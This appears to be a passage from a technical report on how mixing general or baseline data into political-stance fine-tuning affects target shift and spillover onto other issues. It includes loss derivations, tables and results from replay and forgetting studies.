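Two extreme cases show what a given ratio could cost. In full dilution, the model can't tell political issues apart. It gives right-leaning answers at a single rate $q$, whether the question is about guns or immigration. The stance data has right-leaning answers at rate $a$, and the added data consists of baseline answers, in which the original model leaned right at rate $b$. The combined loss is

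$$-(1-r)\big[a\log q+(1-a)\log(1-q)\big]-r\big[b\log q+(1-b)\log(1-q)\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q = (1-r)\,a + r\,b$, so the shift from the original model is

$$q-b = (1-r)(a-b)$$

Without mixing, the shift would be $a-b$, where $a$ is the share of answers that take the trained stance in the stance data and $b$ is that share in the original model's answers. If the original model's own answers make up a share $r$ of the training loss, both the target shift and the spillover shrink to $1-r$ of their unmixed size. For example, suppose the original model leaned right in 20% of its answers on every issue and the stance data always leans right. Training on the stance data alone moves every issue by 80 percentage points, and a 50% mixture moves every issue by 40.

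In full separation, the model can give the trained answer on guns and its old answers on everything else. Both parts of the loss can then reach their minimum together, whatever their weights. The ratio drops out of the final result and affects only the speed of training. Let $x$ be the model's opinion on guns, starting at zero, and $d$ the shift that the stance data calls for. If the stance loss is $\tfrac12(x-d)^2$, then after $k$ small updates with learning rate $\eta$,

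$$x \approx d\left(1-e^{-\eta(1-r)k}\right)$$

A larger $r$ slows the stance's movement, but with enough updates it gets as close to $d$ as the developer wants. Multiplying the number of updates by $1/(1-r)$ exactly cancels the slowdown.

The table shows target retention for a case in which unmixed training covers 95% of the distance to $d$.

| Share of baseline answers | Full dilution | Full separation, same number of updates | Full separation, updates raised by $1/(1-r)$ |
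|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 100% |
| 98% | 2% | 6% | 100% |

A study that fixes the number of updates could therefore find that mixing greatly weakens the trained stance, even in a model that separates the issues perfectly. The earlier toy model, in which the target always moves the full distance, corresponds to training until the model fits both kinds of data.

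A model trained with general instruction data mixed in might learn to distinguish politics from coding and recipes, but not guns from immigration. It would then answer the general examples as before and apply the trained stance to every political question, so mixing at any ratio would reduce neither the target shift nor the spillover.

In the 1:1 economics test, full dilution would leave 50% of the spillover if the general answers carried 50% of the loss weight, or 41% if they carried 59%. The left-leaning model kept between 50% and 59%, depending on which of Graham and colleagues' two figures for its unmixed mean shift is used (+0.20 or +0.17). Its economics stance might have halved too, so this result alone can't show that mixing reduced the spillover more than the trained stance. The right-leaning model kept 12%, well below what dilution predicts, but a small leftward push from the general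 answers could explain that.

### How much political data it takes

Chen and colleagues varied both the number of political answers and their share in a larger set. In both tests, they trained Llama-2-7B on answers about gender and scored it on the economy, immigration and race.

In the test of data quantity, the model trained only on gender answers, using 100, 500 or about 1,000 of them. Training on 100 left-leaning answers brought the economy and race scores close to −1, the left end of the scale, and training on 500 moved them little further. Training on 100 right-leaning answers moved both scores clearly to the right, and each increase in the number of answers moved them further, but by a smaller amount.

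On immigration, fine-tuning on a hundred left-leaning answers produced roughly 85% of the shift seen with the full set, while a hundred right-leaning answers produced almost none of it.

If a developer replaced 900 of 1,000 right-leaning gender answers with other data, nearly all the spillover onto immigration would disappear, even if the added data had no effect. The same swap in a left-leaning set would remove only about 15% of that set's spillover. The developer would learn little about the added data from either result.

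To test the effect of the political data's share, the team kept about 1,000 gender answers and added 10,000 or 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, for mixing ratios of about 91% and 98%. The team reports that even at 98% the political answers could shift the model's scores substantially, and that the pattern across ratios resembled the pattern across amounts. If the shift had shrunk in proportion to the share of political answers, only 2% of it would have remained at the highest ratio. Right-leaning gender answers alone had moved the economic score by 1.25 points, so the remaining shift would have been about 0.02 points.

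Llama-2-7B evidently didn't average the political and general answers. The result is consistent with a model that separates politics from other subjects but not one political issue from another. The comparison is loose because the scores for the mixtures appear only in a chart and the team publishes no retention figures.

The team also trained a model on Alpaca alone, and it moved left. Chen and colleagues suggest that Alpaca has some ideological content. The Alpaca answers may therefore account for some of the leftward shift in the left-leaning mixtures. In the right-leaning mixtures, they probably worked against the trained stance.

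They don't report the gender scores in either test, so it's again unknown whether a 98% ratio weakens the trained stance. The experiment does show that a ratio that high doesn't guarantee low spillover.

### Ratio curves from research on forgetting

Studies of forgetting have measured how much replay reduces performance on the new task at known mixing ratios. The new tasks were skills, facts and styles of text, so the results apply to political stances only by analogy.

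The most detailed curves are in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025). The team pretrained language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on one of twelve kinds of text, such as scientific papers, emails or legal opinions. The fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and web text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning mixture. The team compared 1,500 runs in total.

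They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on web text, and fitted the loss after fine-tuning with the formula

$$L_{\text{web}} = L^{0}_{\text{web}} + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L^0_{\text{web}}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of different fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of web text. The team fitted the constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with the size of the model. In this formula, adding web text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger by a factor of $1+Bp$.

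The fraction of the middle term that survives mixing is $(1+Bp)^{-\alpha}$. The published constants give the following values.

| New text | 0.1% web text | 1% web text | 5% web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| Scientific papers | 73% | 25% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 87% | 49% | 24% |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting. The table supports a more cautious rule, since the same 1% leaves 4% to 49% of this term. Datasets that differ a lot from the pretraining web text, such as the mathematics problems, cause more forgetting and gain more from mixing than datasets that resemble it, such as Wikipedia.

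The lowest loss on held-out text of the new kind barely changed with the mixing ratio, though the models needed more steps to reach it. In runs on 900,000 tokens of emails, adding a little web text lowered that loss by slowing overfitting, but adding too much raised it again. This is close to full separation, whereas full dilution would leave 99% of the forgetting at a 1% ratio.

The 1% figure can be misleading when the dataset is small. A full run on the smallest model processed about 393 million tokens because it repeated the fine-tuning text many times. One per cent of that is nearly four million tokens of web text, more than the entire fine-tuning set in the runs with 3 million tokens or fewer. The best version of each model came before the end of the run, so the amount used was smaller. Even so, a developer who adds 1% to a set of 200 political answers adds only two examples, too few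 to represent much of what the model should keep.

The team also made the test easier by measuring forgetting on the same kind of web text that they mixed in. The political equivalent would be to add baseline answers on immigration and then test the model on immigration. No one knows what share of baseline answers would prevent spillover to issues those answers don't cover.

Kotha and Liang tested whether replay can improve performance on the new task. They trained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, computer code or instruction following, with varying amounts of web text mixed in. They express the benefit as data efficiency, where a value of 1.5 means that training without replay would need 1.5 times as much new data to reach the same loss. At the best replay share, data efficiency was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics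 and 1.09 for code, though one figure caption gives 1.87 for mathematics. Code, which the web text mostly excluded, tolerated less replay than the other two.

The table puts these results beside others on the cost of mixing to a new task.

| Experiment | Model size | Added share | Result on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues, twelve kinds of text | 41 million to 1.27 billion | 1% | Loss barely changed |
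| Kotha and Liang, web navigation | 8 billion | Varied | Up to 4.5% better |
| Kotha and Liang, Basque | 8 billion | Varied | Up to 2% better |
| Shi and colleagues, new facts | 3 to 4 billion | 50% | 102% of what the model learned without replay |
| Kaczér and colleagues, questions in Faroese | 7 billion | About 5% | 40.9% correct, compared with 41.6% |

In a small reinforcement-learning test by Kaczér and colleagues, a model trained partly on general answers also solved slightly more mathematics problems than one trained without them.

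None of these experiments found that replay did much harm to the new task, but it can do some. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, replay stopped helping when the model had already seen three quarters of the new data during pretraining, and it sometimes raised the loss on the new task. Political fine-tuning may be closer to that case than to their Basque example. Pretraining data probably contains many arguments about gun control, so the model has to learn to answer as an opponent of gun control rather than learn what opponents think. If so, a developer shouldn't expect general data to strengthen a political stance, even if it does little harm.

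Unlike these tasks, opinions may also conflict with the replayed data. Learning Basque doesn't contradict an English web page, but a stance against gun control may conflict with baseline answers on immigration if the model has linked the two issues.

### Why one ratio doesn't carry over

A calculation for a single update shows how such a conflict would raise the cost of mixing. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the stance loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $g_a$ the gradient of the loss on the added data. A small update changes the stance loss by about

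$$-\eta\left[(1-r)\,\lVert g_s\rVert^2 + r\,g_s\cdot g_a\right]$$

If the two gradients are unrelated, $g_s \cdot g_a$ is zero and the added data only slows the stance by a factor of $1-r$. If they point partly in opposite directions, the product is negative and each update also undoes some of the stance. Progress stops when the ratio reaches

$$r^* = \frac{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2 - g_s\cdot g_a}$$

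If the stance data and the added data have gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.1 between them, the stance keeps improving until the added data has 91% of the loss weight. The limit falls to 67% at a cosine of −0.5 and to 50% when the gradients are exactly opposite.

The limit also changes during training. Baseline answers have an average gradient of zero at first, so they hardly oppose the stance. As the model's other opinions drift, $g_a$ grows, while $g_s$ shrinks because the model is learning the stance. A ratio that doesn't interfere with learning the stance in the first hundred updates could therefore do so later. Opposite-stance answers on other issues oppose any shared political component from the first update, so they should reach the limit sooner. Coding answers may never conflict much with the stance, but for the same reason they may protect other opinions less. No political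 mixing study seems to have measured these gradients.

The learning rate matters because a higher rate moves the model further with each example. In the formula for full separation, doubling $\eta$ has the same effect as doubling the number of updates. Batch size also matters because it changes the number of updates. Gemma-3 12B went through the economics answers twice as often as GPT-4.1, but in batches of 16, so it received only about 100 updates instead of 800. That may be one reason Gemma's opinions moved less. A ratio chosen for GPT-4.1 could be needlessly high for Gemma with those settings.

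The learning-rate schedule can also affect how much replay helps with the new task. Kotha and Liang first used separate schedules for pretraining and fine-tuning, as a developer would with a published model. When they used one continuous schedule instead, the data efficiency of replay for code rose from 1.09 to 1.53. Before either comparison, they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for training without replay. Otherwise, replay might have looked useful only because the unmixed training was badly tuned.

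Training for more epochs tends to increase spillover. In Graham and colleagues' tests on Gemma, going from four epochs to eight increased the average judged shift on other topics from −0.035 to −0.039 after right-leaning training and from +0.073 to +0.087 after left-leaning training. On forced choices, the rightward shift grew from −0.12 to −0.18. The team didn't vary the number of epochs when training on a mixture, so it isn't known whether added data offsets this increase.

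Mixing in other data might not keep limiting spillover if the added examples repeat along with the political ones. After several passes, a model may have memorised 200 general answers, and their loss is then too small to do much to counteract the political training. Kotha and Liang avoided this by drawing new web text throughout training. A developer can do the same by using a different set of general or baseline answers in each epoch. Over four epochs, the model then sees four times as many different examples at the same ratio.

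Research on model size gives a developer no clear reason to raise or lower the ratio for a larger model. Larger models forgot less in Bethune and colleagues' experiments, but Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are more open to ideological change after comparing GPT-2-XL, two sizes of Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. The models in that comparison differ in much more than size, and Llama-2-13B shifted less than Llama-2-7B because it started further left.

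A developer could train the model at several mixing ratios, such as 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%, rather than copy one, using the same stance answers each time. They would save the model periodically during each run and score its target shift and spillover. They could then compare each mixture with the unmixed model at the same target shift, say −0.20 on the economics scale. If a mixture never reaches −0.20, its ratio is too high for the stance the developer wants.
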